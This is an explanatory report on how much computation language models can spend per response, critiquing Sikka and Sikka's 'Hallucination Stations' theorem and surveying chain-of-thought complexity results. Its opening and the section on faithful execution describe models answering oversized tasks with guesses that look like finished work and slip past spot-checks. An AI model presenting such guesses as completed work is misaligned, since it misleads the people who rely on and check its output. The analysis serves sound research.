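# When a task needs more computation than a language model's response allows, and why spot-checks can miss the guessing

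## How a language model spends computation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time, doing a bounded amount of arithmetic for each piece. Many tasks people give these models, such as reconciling a ledger, planning a delivery route or comparing every clause of a contract with every other, take more work as the input grows, and sometimes the work grows very fast. At some size, the task needs more computation than one response allows. The model will often answer anyway, and the answer can look so much like finished work that a reader who checks a few lines finds nothing wrong. Researchers disagree about where the limit lies, and even about whether models reach it or stop short of it.

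### Tokens, layers and the generation loop

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "walked" may split into "walk" and "ed". To produce one token, the network runs once over all the text so far. This run, called a forward pass, turns each token into a long list of numbers, sends the lists through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software around the network picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of the response, or when the response reaches a length limit.

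In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions in the text to each position, and another step then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so layer 12 cannot start until layer 11 has finished. The designers set the number of layers before training, so the limit on sequential steps within a pass is the same for a hard question as for an easy one.

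The total amount of arithmetic also doesn't depend on what the question asks. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, counted the operations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. On any prompt of 17 tokens, it performs 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations (single additions, multiplications and the like). The count is the same for two of their prompts, one asking for a detailed explanation of renewable energy and the other for a number whose square equals four times its double minus twelve, which is a quadratic equation with the solutions 2 and 6.

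Almost none of the model's 109 billion operations have to wait for each other. They would be plenty for solving a quadratic equation if the model could arrange them one after another as it liked. Dividing the total by 17 tokens gives about 6.4 billion operations per token, or roughly two for each of the model's 3.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One multiplies by the parameter, and the other adds the product to a running sum. The multiplications in one such batch don't depend on each other, so a chip with enough circuits could do them all at once. The chip can also do many of the additions at once. Adding up 4,096 numbers takes 4,095 additions but only 12 rounds, since the chip can add 2,048 pairs together, then 1,024 pairs of the results, and so on until one number is left.

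Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers. If each layer performs about ten operations of this kind in sequence, the longest chain in which every operation has to wait for the one before is about 3,000 rounds long. That estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would bring it near 109 billion. It also overstates how many steps of a task the model can do in sequence, because most of the rounds only add up products. The number of layers is a more useful measure, though a loose one, because a single layer can sometimes complete more than one step and some steps take several layers.

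Two tasks that each need 60 squarings show the difference. In the first, the model gets 60 numbers and has to square each of them. In the second, it gets one number and has to square it, add 1, and keep the last six digits, 60 times in a row. The squarings in the first task are independent, so more arithmetic per layer helps. In the second, each round needs the result of the round before, and no known formula jumps ahead, so the rounds are serial steps and more arithmetic per layer does not reduce their number. A longer prompt does not help either. Llama-3.2-3B would perform more than a thousand times as many operations on a prompt of 17,000 tokens as on one of 17, but those operations would still pass through the same 28 layers.

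### Written steps and the response budget

A language model can carry out more steps in sequence by writing out intermediate results. The token that one pass produces becomes input to the next pass, which starts again at the first layer. If the model writes down the result of round one, the next passes can use it to work out round two. Later passes can also reuse stored intermediate values from earlier positions, but each layer can use only what the layer below it computed there, so a finished result gets back to the first layer only as a written token.

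A model's chain of thought is the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. A thousand tokens of
chain of thought allow Llama-3.2-3B to apply up to 28,000 layers in series instead of 28. Depth may not be the only constraint on a single token. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses the limit on how much information can reach the point where the model produces a token to prove minimum lengths for some chains of thought.

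Current models routinely write long chains of thought, and providers count the tokens in them as reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI hides them from the user and bills them as output. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, which leaves 162 for everything else.

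The response budget is the largest number of tokens, including reasoning, that a model is allowed to use on one response, or the largest number it uses in practice. The two can differ greatly. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is allowed up to 128,000 tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that draws on the vendors' own pages. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same limit for the company's September flagship. These limits are partly the provider's decision about its service. Anthropic limits Claude Opus 5 to 128,000 tokens on ordinary requests but allows it 300,000 in a beta version of its batch service.

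Developers can set a lower cap. If reasoning uses it up, OpenAI returns a response with the status "incomplete", possibly with no visible text, so people are unlikely to mistake it for finished work.

When the model itself ends a response early, the response carries no such mark, and how early it ends depends in part on a setting called effort. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of developer documentation, lists five levels for Fable 5.2: low, medium, high (the default), xhigh and max. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level the model still reasons about a hard problem, but less than at a higher one. Anthropic warns that its smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early when it runs at low effort on long prompts for agents. Developers still have a reason to use fewer tokens, because a response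 that fills the ceiling costs $5.12 at the $40 per million output tokens that TecAdmin gives for Fable 5.2.

### How the cost of a task grows

Whether 128,000 tokens is a lot depends on the task's time complexity, meaning how the number of elementary steps in a procedure grows with its input. Given a list of n parcels and their weights, you can find the heaviest in n steps by looking at each parcel once. To find the three parcels whose combined weight is closest to 50 kilograms, you can try all n(n−1)(n−2)/6 trios. To find the selection of any size that comes closest to filling a van, you can try all 2ⁿ possible selections, since each parcel is either in or out.

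| Parcels | Heaviest parcel (linear) | Best trio (cubic) | Best selection (exponential) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 100 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 166,167,000 | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

Big-O notation describes this growth by keeping only the fastest-growing term and dropping constant factors. For large n, the number of trios is close to n³/6, so trying them all takes O(n³) steps, read as "order n cubed". Ten times as many parcels therefore means about a thousand times as many steps. Finding the heaviest parcel takes O(n) steps. Trying every selection takes O(2ⁿ) steps, so each extra parcel doubles the work.

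Suppose a model used one token per step and had a limit of 128,000 tokens. It could easily go through every trio of 10 parcels, but not every trio of 100. Going through every selection would exceed the limit at 17 parcels, which have 131,072 possible selections. One token per step is a rough assumption, since a written step usually takes several tokens and a single pass may handle several simple steps at once. This hardly matters when the number of steps grows exponentially, because a limit a thousand times higher would allow only about ten more parcels. The table also gives a reason to distrust small tests, since all three procedures look feasible at 10 parcels.

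The number of steps needed to answer a question depends on the procedure used. Sorting the parcels by weight first makes it possible to find the best trio in O(n²) steps, roughly half a million for 1,000 parcels instead of 166 million. When the weights are arbitrary, every known exact procedure for finding the best selection takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of parcels.

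### Doing the work and being right without it

Faithful execution means reaching the answer by carrying out the steps the task requires, or others that guarantee the same result. Sorting the parcels first counts, as does writing a correct program and running it. With a program, the model uses its tokens to write the code, and a computer carries out the steps. A guess is an answer reached any other way, whether or not it is correct. To catch guesses without redoing all the work, people commonly use a spot-check, which means checking a sample of the items or steps and accepting the whole if the sample passes. If they check only the results, they cannot distinguish a lucky guess from an answer the model worked out.

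Some correct answers come from memory. Asked for the 100th prime number, a model may produce 541 because that number stands in countless tables, without testing a single candidate. Nothing in the act of recall guarantees the answer, so it is a guess in the sense used here, even if a well-informed one. Asked for the 100th prime that does not end in 3, the model probably has no table to fall back on. (Recalling that 7 × 8 is 56 in the middle of a long multiplication is another matter, since there the procedure still determines the result.)

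A model that uses a valid shortcut is not guessing. Sikka and Sikka give the example of listing every string of a given length that a set of tokens can form. With two tokens and a length of 20, there are 1,048,576 strings, and a model asked to list them must write them all, because the list is the answer. They wrongly put the question of how many such strings exist in the same class. The number is 2²⁰, and a model that computes it with twenty doublings has done all the work the question requires without listing any strings. But if no token may appear twice in a row, only two strings are possible, and a model that still answers 1,048,576 has applied the formula where it does not hold.

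A model can also be right by luck, since random guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. Sikka and Sikka count an "accidentally" correct answer as a hallucination, their term for a model's false or unfounded output, and this report likewise counts it as a guess. A reader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether it came from luck, memory or a sound shortcut. This is the normal situation when the reasoning is hidden, as OpenAI offers at most a summary of the chain of thought.

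Suppose a model gets a list of 100 parcels and, in a few hundred tokens, names the wrong trio as the best. The forward pass may have done too little arithmetic for the task, as in Sikka and Sikka's theorem that tasks requiring enough computation are beyond any response. The model may have needed more written steps than it had room for. It may have had ample room but stopped with most of its allowed tokens unused. Or the test may have required an answer format that left no room for the work. Defenders of these explanations disagree about what runs out and whether the model could have avoided the shortfall, and the wrong answer alone cannot settle either question.

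## The view that costly tasks are beyond any response

One explanation for the wrong trio is that the work could not fit in any response. Varin Sikka of Stanford University and Vishal Sikka of the software company Vianai Systems defend this view in *Hallucination Stations*, the paper with the operation count for Llama-3.2-3B. They argue that a model cannot carry out a task that takes more operations than its core computation, and that any answer it gives to such a task is a hallucination. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Few people noticed it until Wired covered it, and some headlines claimed more than the paper does, such as Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Sikka and Sikka are right that some tasks are too big for any response, but several steps of their argument fail, and the argument does not show which tasks are too big.

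### The argument from the cost of attention

The core computation is attention, which compares every token with every other. A text of N tokens has N² pairs, and each comparison multiplies two lists of d numbers, one for each token, so attention takes on the order of N²·d operations.

Sikka and Sikka give the fuller count as N²·d + N·d². They drop the second term because prompts can now run to a million tokens, far more than d. But in their own measurement, the dropped term is much larger. For a 17-token prompt on Llama-3.2-3B, which has a d of 3,072, N²·d comes to about 25 million operations over all 28 layers, out of the 109 billion they counted. By a rough estimate, attention exceeds the rest of the computation only at about 20,000 tokens. This barely affects an argument about growth, but for short prompts the formula gives far too low a count.

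They then compare N²·d with the cost of particular tasks. Listing every string of k tokens from a set of n takes on the order of nᵏ steps. Multiplying two n×n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result requires n of them. Their other examples include finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, joining database tables and simulating fluids. They apply the same limit to agents, which are language models that take actions such as booking travel or filing taxes, because agents run on the same computation.

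Theorem 1 of the paper covers prompts of N tokens that contain a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" to such a prompt. Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. They add as a corollary that for some tasks no language model can verify the result either.

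### One pass or a whole response

The bound of N²·d applies to one forward pass. The model runs a pass for every token it writes, so a bound on the whole response has to grow with the number of tokens written, which Theorem 1 doesn't include. At 6.4 billion operations per token, a response of 10,000 tokens takes Llama-3.2-3B at least 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times the count for the 17-token prompt.

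The software writer Hillel Wayne raised this objection on the programmers' forum Lobsters, in a thread called *Hallucination Stations*. By the same reasoning, Wayne wrote, a processor could not sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle, yet it can sort one if it runs for enough cycles. He added that a language model can solve any decidable problem, meaning any yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly, if it makes enough predictions. This last claim needs a response of unlimited length and a model that gets every step right, neither of which any product offers, but the objection to the theorem holds without it.

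The paper's wording on this point changed between versions. In the first version, of 10 July 2025, Sikka and Sikka state that generating a single token takes about N²·d operations. In the third version, posted five days later, N²·d is the number of operations needed to produce "the resulting sequence", which a reader can easily take to mean the whole response. In descriptions of attention, that sequence is the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In the third version's passage on listing strings, Sikka and Sikka still assign an N²·d calculation to each token.

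It also adds a sentence in which Sikka and Sikka grant that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Suppose one copy of a model writes 500 tokens of working and passes the whole text to a second copy, which continues from there. The two copies do the same computation as one copy that keeps writing after token 500, so if the pair can exceed the bound, a single model with a longer response can too.

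Sikka and Sikka consider reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and say that "intuitively" these don't escape the limit. They argue that each pass still does the same bounded amount of computation, and that a single step of the task may need more. But this is an obstacle only if the step can't be broken into smaller ones. Any procedure a computer can run consists of elementary steps. A matrix product, for example, consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum.

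They also argue that the token budget for reasoning is far smaller than many complex tasks need. This argument is much better, but it places the limit in the response budget instead of in N²·d, which implies that a larger budget would help. As evidence, they cite experiments by Apple researchers with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but the interpretation of those experiments is disputed. They promised a more rigorous analysis of reasoning models in later work but appear not to have published it.

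### Hard problems exist, but which ones?

Proving that a task is beyond a given amount of computation requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every correct procedure takes more steps than that amount allows, including procedures nobody has thought of yet. The hierarchy theorem gives a lower bound only for problems that mathematicians construct for the purpose.

Hartmanis and Stearns proved that a computer can solve more problems when given enough extra time. In the modern form of the theorem, if t₂(n) grows faster than t₁(n) times its logarithm, then some yes-or-no problem is solvable in t₂(n) steps but not in t₁(n). The proof builds such a problem. Its input is the text of a program, and the task is to run that program on its own text for up to t₂(n) steps and then give the opposite of its answer. (The logarithm covers the extra steps needed to run one program inside another.) No program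 that always finishes within t₁(n) steps can solve this problem, because on some version of its own text the right answer is the opposite of the one it gives. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a theorem of this kind for chains of thought.

The 1965 theorem does not show that matrix multiplication or route planning is one of the hard problems. *The ceiling problem*, a Financial Express opinion column that endorses the paper, explains the theorem by saying that no cleverness can solve a thousand-piece jigsaw in the time a ten-piece one takes. That may well be true, but it would need a separate proof.

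*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot compose functions when their domains are large enough. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much information the parts of a computation have to exchange. Finding someone's grandparent in a family tree is an example of function composition, because it means applying "parent of" twice. The proof covers only one layer, whereas a response applies many layers many times.

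The phrase "O(n³) or higher" is also a problem, because O(n³) is an upper bound on the number of steps. A procedure that takes n steps is also O(n³), so read literally, Theorem 1 covers a task as easy as finding the heaviest of n parcels. Sikka and Sikka presumably mean tasks for which even the best possible procedure needs about n³ steps. Matrix multiplication is not one of them, because in 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes about n^2.81 steps.

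Even if n³ were the true minimum, the model would still have enough computation by the paper's own count. Two n×n matrices have 2n² entries, and each entry takes at least one token, so N is at least 2n² and N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d. This is larger than n³ for every n, and the gap widens as the matrices grow.

| Size of each matrix | Fewest tokens in the prompt | N²·d, with d = 3,072 | Multiplications needed |
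|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 × 10 | 200 | about 123 million | 1,000 |
| 100 × 100 | 20,000 | about 1.2 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Sikka and Sikka limit their claim of impossibility to matrices whose dimensions exceed the size of the model's vocabulary. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and a square matrix of that size has more than 16 billion entries. No current model could read such a matrix because the prompt would be too long, but that limit doesn't depend on vocabulary size, which does not appear in N²·d.

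The same mismatch affects every cubic task in a short prompt. If n is smaller than N and N is no larger than d, then n³ is smaller than N²·d. For Llama-3.2-3B, d is 3,072, so no task of exactly n³ steps exceeds the bound in a prompt of up to 3,072 tokens. Tasks whose number of steps grows exponentially can exceed it, and so can cubic tasks in much longer prompts if n is close to N.

### Checking the shortest tour

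In a corollary, Sikka and Sikka extend the limit to agents that check each other. They argue that if one agent carries out a task that takes n³ steps, a second agent cannot reliably verify the result, because verification would also need at least n³ steps and is "often harder than the task itself". Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, finding the shortest round trip through n cities. To confirm that a tour is the shortest, they say, a checker has to compare it with all (n−1)!/2 possible tours, which is about 10¹⁷ for 20 cities.

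Anyone who can find the shortest tour can also check a claimed one by finding the shortest tour, adding up the lengths of both and comparing them. For 20 cities, checking takes at most 40 additions and one comparison more than finding the shortest tour, so it cannot be much harder.

The figure of 10¹⁷ also depends on Sikka and Sikka's condition that the checker use no precomputed bounds, heuristics or other approximations. Even without these, a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the exact answer much faster. It finds and stores the best path through each small group of cities, then uses the stored paths to build those through larger groups. This takes on the order of n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 420 million for 20. At one token per step, that is still thousands of times more than a response of 128,000 tokens can hold, but an ordinary laptop can do it in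 seconds.

Wayne objects that the corollary confuses the time to solve a problem with the time to verify a solution, since a problem can take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time (n to some fixed power) to verify. He is right about the general step. A dispatcher who wants any tour under 500 kilometres can confirm that a given tour qualifies with 20 additions, however long it took to find. Cook (2025) points out in *Automation and Validation* that such gaps are common. But the objection doesn't settle the shortest-tour example, because nobody knows a quick way to confirm in every case that no shorter tour exists.

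Software fits the corollary better. Writing a program that sorts a list is easy, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it sorts correctly. Two correct programs may have almost nothing in common, so a checker who has written one can't verify another just by comparing them. Sikka and Sikka mention model checking, which explores every state a system can reach, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. In these cases verification can be harder than the task, but it is harder for people and ordinary computers too, so we can learn little from them about language models in particular.

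### What a limit on the response rules out

Some tasks are still beyond any response if a product limits the length of both the prompt and the response. The model then runs a limited number of passes, each with a limited number of operations, which caps the total operations for any response. It cannot faithfully execute a task for which every procedure takes more operations than that, or write out an answer longer than the response limit.

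The length limit shows that some tasks won't fit in a response, without any complexity theory. Two tokens can form 131,072 strings of length 17, and listing them all takes 2,228,224 tokens, about 17 times what Claude Fable 5.2 may write in one response. N²·d gives the wrong result here. For a prompt of 30 tokens and a d of 3,072, it comes to 2,764,800, which would be enough for the whole list.

The limit is much harder to locate when the answer is short. Sikka and Sikka propose prompting a model to do any task with X floating-point operations, where X is more than the model performs in its response. This works only if the task has no shortcut, and shortcuts can be hard to spot. The earlier example of serial work, 60 rounds of squaring a number, adding 1 and keeping the last six digits, has one. Starting from 0, rounds 13 and 19 both give 948,901, so the results repeat every six rounds from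 round 13 on. Round 60 therefore gives the same digits as round 18, which are 474,330. Computing 19 rounds and dividing by six is enough to find the result of 60 rounds, or even a trillion. For most tasks of practical interest, nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists.

A model that cannot do the work can say that the task is too large instead of making up an answer. Futurism reports that OpenAI researchers reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, since models "can abstain when uncertain". Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces errors to the objectives of training, which would produce some errors even if the training data had none. Its analysis does not depend on the transformer design. In a talk with the same title, Santosh Vempala lists computational complexity as one possible source of such errors, along with too few examples and a poor model.

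Sikka and Sikka count even a lucky correct answer as a hallucination, so Theorem 1 is about how a model reaches its answer, and a perfect score on tasks that need more computation than a response allows would not refute it. Vishal Sikka has since used the word even more broadly, saying in NDTV Profit's *'Current Gen AI Is Inherently Hallucinatory'* that "every response from LLM is hallucinating". By that definition, the theorem would hold for easy tasks too, and the amount of computation a task needs would be irrelevant.

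Neither of the two appears to have answered the objection that a response has many passes. Vishal Sikka did limit the claim to "a pure LLM" in a Wired interview that Futurism quotes, and he agreed that people can build components around a model that overcome the limitation. One such component is a computer that runs code the model writes. That computer could carry out the 420 million steps of Held and Karp's method.

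## The view that the number of written steps sets the limit

Sikka and Sikka's bound leaves out the length of the response, which other theorists treat as the central quantity. These theorists ask how many intermediate steps a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, must write before it can answer a given kind of question. On their view, a model names the wrong trio of parcels because its chain of thought was too short for the task. Their theorems are more careful than Theorem 1. By their standard, matrix multiplication, one of Sikka and Sikka's main examples, needs very little sequential work.

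### What fits in one forward pass

Complexity theorists model a forward pass as a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from their input bits. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, while their depth stays within a fixed limit. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and all except NOT can take any number of inputs.

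A transformer with a fixed number of layers fits this description. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that every problem a standard transformer can solve in one pass lies in TC⁰, assuming the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) extend the result to any constant number of passes in *Ceiling of a Task*. For example, a TC⁰ circuit can still compute a response that never exceeds 50 tokens, however long the input, though the circuit is deeper.

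*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) places addition, multiplication, finding the median of a list and parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s) in TC⁰, despite the class's fixed depth. TC⁰ also includes multiplying matrices of whole numbers, because you can read each entry of the result off a single product of two large numbers. For example, a row containing 2 and 3 and a column containing 4 and 5 give the entry 2×4 + 3×5 = 23. If you write the row as 2003 and the column, in reverse order, as 5004, their product is 10,023,012, and its middle three digits are 023. Longer rows and larger numbers only need more zeros in between. A circuit can compute all n² entries in parallel, so its depth stays the same as the matrices grow, even though the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications.

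A task in TC⁰ may still be too hard for an actual transformer in one pass. Amiri and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits. The models succeeded at every length tested when they used a suitable chain of thought, but failed to generalise without one, mainly because they got the middle digits wrong.

Theorists believe that several problems lie outside TC⁰, including deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another, solving systems of linear equalities, and simulating every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state after each symbol. Nobody has proved that any of these problems lies outside TC⁰. The belief about automata rests on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, and the beliefs about graphs and equations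 rest on similar conjectures.

Tracking five cups while someone rearranges them is an automaton task of this kind. In the version that He and colleagues use, there are 60 permitted rearrangements, and the model reads a list of n of them and must name the single rearrangement with the same overall effect. A random guess is right one time in 60. A proof that a task lies outside TC⁰ usually shows only that a shallow circuit fails on some inputs, so a model without a chain might still answer almost all inputs correctly. The result for the cups is much stronger, because if the conjecture about NC¹ holds, no constant number of passes does noticeably better than guessing once the list is long enough. The researchers also trained small transformers on such tasks, with 8 to 128 rearrangements. Those that wrote the running result after every rearrangement solved every length, but when the researchers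 varied the number of written steps, only chains with one step per rearrangement worked.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit on a single pass that doesn't depend on a conjecture. They extended the function-composition result in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* from one layer to many. As *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states their theorem, a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if H·d·p is at most n^(2^(−4L)). H is the number of attention heads (the units that each gather information from earlier positions), d is the size of each head, p is the precision in bits and n is the prompt length.

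The theorem does not apply to any real model. For Llama-3.2-3B, H·d is 3,072, so at 16-bit precision the left side of the theorem's condition is 49,152. Even a single layer of that size would meet the condition only for prompts of more than 10⁷⁵ tokens, and each further layer makes the required prompt enormously longer.

### What written steps add

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes, one cell at a time, and can move left or right after each step. TIME(r) stands for the yes-or-no problems that some Turing machine solves in on the order of r(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. CoT(r) stands for those that some transformer solves after writing on the order of r(n) tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

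TIME(r) ⊆ CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r² + n²)

if the class on the right is allowed some extra logarithmic factors. The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the class before it is also in the class after it.

The proof of the left half uses a transformer that writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer keeps no copy of the tape, so it has to find the current cell's contents by attending to the token from the last time the machine wrote to that cell.

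This is awkward because attention computes averages. If the machine is 3 cells to the right of its starting point, that distance appears as 3/6 after six steps but as 3/10 after ten. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with 1 divided by the number of steps. The pairs (3/6, 1/6) and (3/10, 1/10) both point in the direction of (3, 1), so a normalisation step that scales them to the same length makes them identical. Pairs for other cells point in other directions.

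The right half holds because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer. Each of the n + r tokens attends to all the tokens before it, which takes on the order of (n + r)² comparisons in total. This grows at the same rate as r² + n².

How much a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input:

- With about log n steps, or roughly 17 for an input of 100,000 tokens, a transformer gains little or nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps would help. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, a 2024 proof by Li and colleagues shows that such short chains stay within TC⁰.
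- With n steps, it can simulate any finite automaton by writing down the state after each symbol. This covers the five cups.
- With n² steps, it can find out whether a path connects two nodes of a directed graph.
- With any polynomial number of steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model would probably be intractable in practice.

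The transformer in these constructions is idealised. It uses more digits for its numbers as the text grows, and each attention head attends equally to the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. Its normalisation step is also modified so that it can rescale part of a list of numbers separately. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the model's weights themselves, so their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

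### More steps, more problems

The two inclusions don't show whether a slightly longer chain always lets transformers solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, a preprint by Thanh Le, A. Pavan and N. V. Vinodchandran, settles this for chains at least as long as the input. For every well-behaved r(n) ≥ n and every ε > 0, they prove that

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

where ⊊ means that the larger class contains everything in the smaller one and at least one more problem. For example, some problem is solvable with n^1.01 written steps but not with any fixed multiple of n.

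Hartmanis and Stearns proved their theorem for ordinary computers with a program that runs another program and reverses its answer. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran point out that there is no natural way for one transformer to take another as input and run it, so they use Turing machines instead. Merrill and Sabharwal's inclusions imply that CoT(r) lies within TIME(r³) and that TIME(r⁹) lies within CoT(r⁹). TIME(r⁹) is strictly larger than TIME(r³) by Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem, so CoT(r⁹) is strictly larger than CoT(r). This separation is very coarse, since r⁹ is already 10¹⁸ when r is 100.

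The result can be refined by padding, which means adding blank symbols to an input so that the same number of steps is small relative to its length. Suppose n² steps solved nothing that n steps can't. Take any problem that a transformer solves in n³ steps, and an input of 100 tokens, which takes 1,000,000 steps. Adding 1,000 blanks makes the input 1,100 tokens long. Since 1,000,000 is less than 1,100², the assumption implies that some transformer solves the padded version in about 1,100 steps. Another transformer could take the original 100 tokens, write the 1,000 blanks itself and then carry out those 1,100 steps, for a total of about 2,100. That is less than 100², so n² steps would be enough for every problem that n³ steps can solve.

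Repeating the argument would raise n³ to n⁵ and then to n⁹, which contradicts the coarse separation, so the assumption must be false. Most of the technical work in the proof is making a transformer ignore the blanks, which its attention would otherwise include.

The theorem proves that such problems exist, but it doesn't identify a useful one. It relies on nearly the same idealised transformer as Merrill and Sabharwal's. It describes how the number of steps needed grows with input length, so it can't show that any particular input needs more than 128,000 tokens. The question is open for chains shorter than the input, and padding doesn't apply to them.

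### From running time to the length of a chain

Tomlinson and colleagues derive a minimum chain length for a task from its running time. Suppose every algorithm for the task takes at least t(n) steps on an input of length n. An ordinary computer can run a transformer, so letting the transformer write its chain and then answer is itself an algorithm for the task. If each pass takes about n² steps and the chain has r tokens, the whole computation takes about r·n² steps. This can't be less than t(n), so r has to be at least about t(n)/n². For a task that needs n³ steps, the chain has to grow at least in proportion to the input length.

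The figure of n² per pass is reasonable only while the text stays close to its original length and the model recomputes everything at each pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's inclusion allows for both longer text and the reuse of stored values. It requires r² + n² to reach t(n), apart from logarithmic factors, so r must be at least about the square root of t(n) when t(n) is much larger than n². For t(n) = n³ and an input of 100 tokens, this gives about 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, instead of the 100 that dividing by n² gives. For t(n) = n⁵, the square root gives n^2.5. Dividing by n² gives n³, which is too high because late passes in such a long chain take far more than n² operations.

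Neither formula helps much with practical tasks, because both require a proof that the running time t(n) exceeds n². Tomlinson and colleagues note that proven lower bounds beyond order n are "virtually nonexistent" for specific problems.

In some cases, a conjecture can take the place of the missing proof. Choosing the parcels that come closest to filling a van is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, no chain of polynomial length can solve the parcel problem for all inputs. But this doesn't give the number of tokens needed for a list of 100 parcels.

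### Limits on the flow of information

Tomlinson and colleagues base their main results on an abstract model, the bounded attention prefix oracle, which limits the flow of information but not the amount of computation. These results don't use running time. When the text is cut in two, the computation after the cut receives a summary of everything before it, at most *a* bits long, and can also look up *b* individual tokens. The summary can't depend on anything after the cut, because in a language model earlier positions receive no information from later ones. The limits *a* and *b* stay fixed as the text grows, and the method has to work for every possible cut.

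Parity is easy under these rules. One bit is enough to record whether the number of 1s before the cut is odd, and the computation after the cut can do the rest.

Majority, the question whether more than half of the bits are 1s, is hard. Suppose the summary has one bit, and consider three strings of 20 bits with 9, 10 and 11 ones. There are only two possible summaries, so at least two of the strings must share one. This is the pigeonhole principle. If the strings with 9 and 10 ones share a summary, add a 1 to the end of each. They now have 10 and 11 ones out of 21, so the correct answers differ. But the computation after the cut receives the same summary in both cases, and it has to give the same answer. (Adding a 1 also separates 9 from 11, and adding a 0 separates 10 from 11.)

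The model could still distinguish the two strings by looking up individual tokens, so the proof makes the strings identical at every position the model looks up. Each token in a chain of thought adds b more look-ups, but if the chain is short enough compared with the input, the proof can make the strings identical at those positions too. The model then writes the same chain for both strings and gets one of them wrong. A correct chain for majority must therefore grow at least in proportion to n.

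Tomlinson and colleagues prove the same for triplet matching, the task of deciding whether any two numbers in a list and the last number add up to a multiple of some m. For graph reachability, the task of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges.

For triplet matching, they also show that a chain whose length is proportional to n is enough. For each number, the model writes the value that would complete a match, and attention searches the whole list for it at once. A list of 1,000 numbers takes about 2,000 tokens, whereas trying the pairs one by one would take almost 500,000 steps. A single written token can replace hundreds of elementary steps when those steps don't depend on each other's results.

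The proven minimum for majority can be small in practice. It is roughly n divided by b·2^(2a+2), where n is the length of the string, a is the number of bits in the summary and b is the number of look-ups. With a one-bit summary and one look-up, a string of 1,000 bits needs at least 62 tokens. Each extra bit in the summary divides this by four, and a ten-bit summary removes the need for a chain, because ten bits can hold any count from 0 to 1,000. The chain length a real model needs therefore depends on how much information it can reliably carry forward in one pass, which the theory doesn't establish. That amount is probably small, since GPT-5.2 fell to chance on longer inputs when the same researchers turned off its reasoning.

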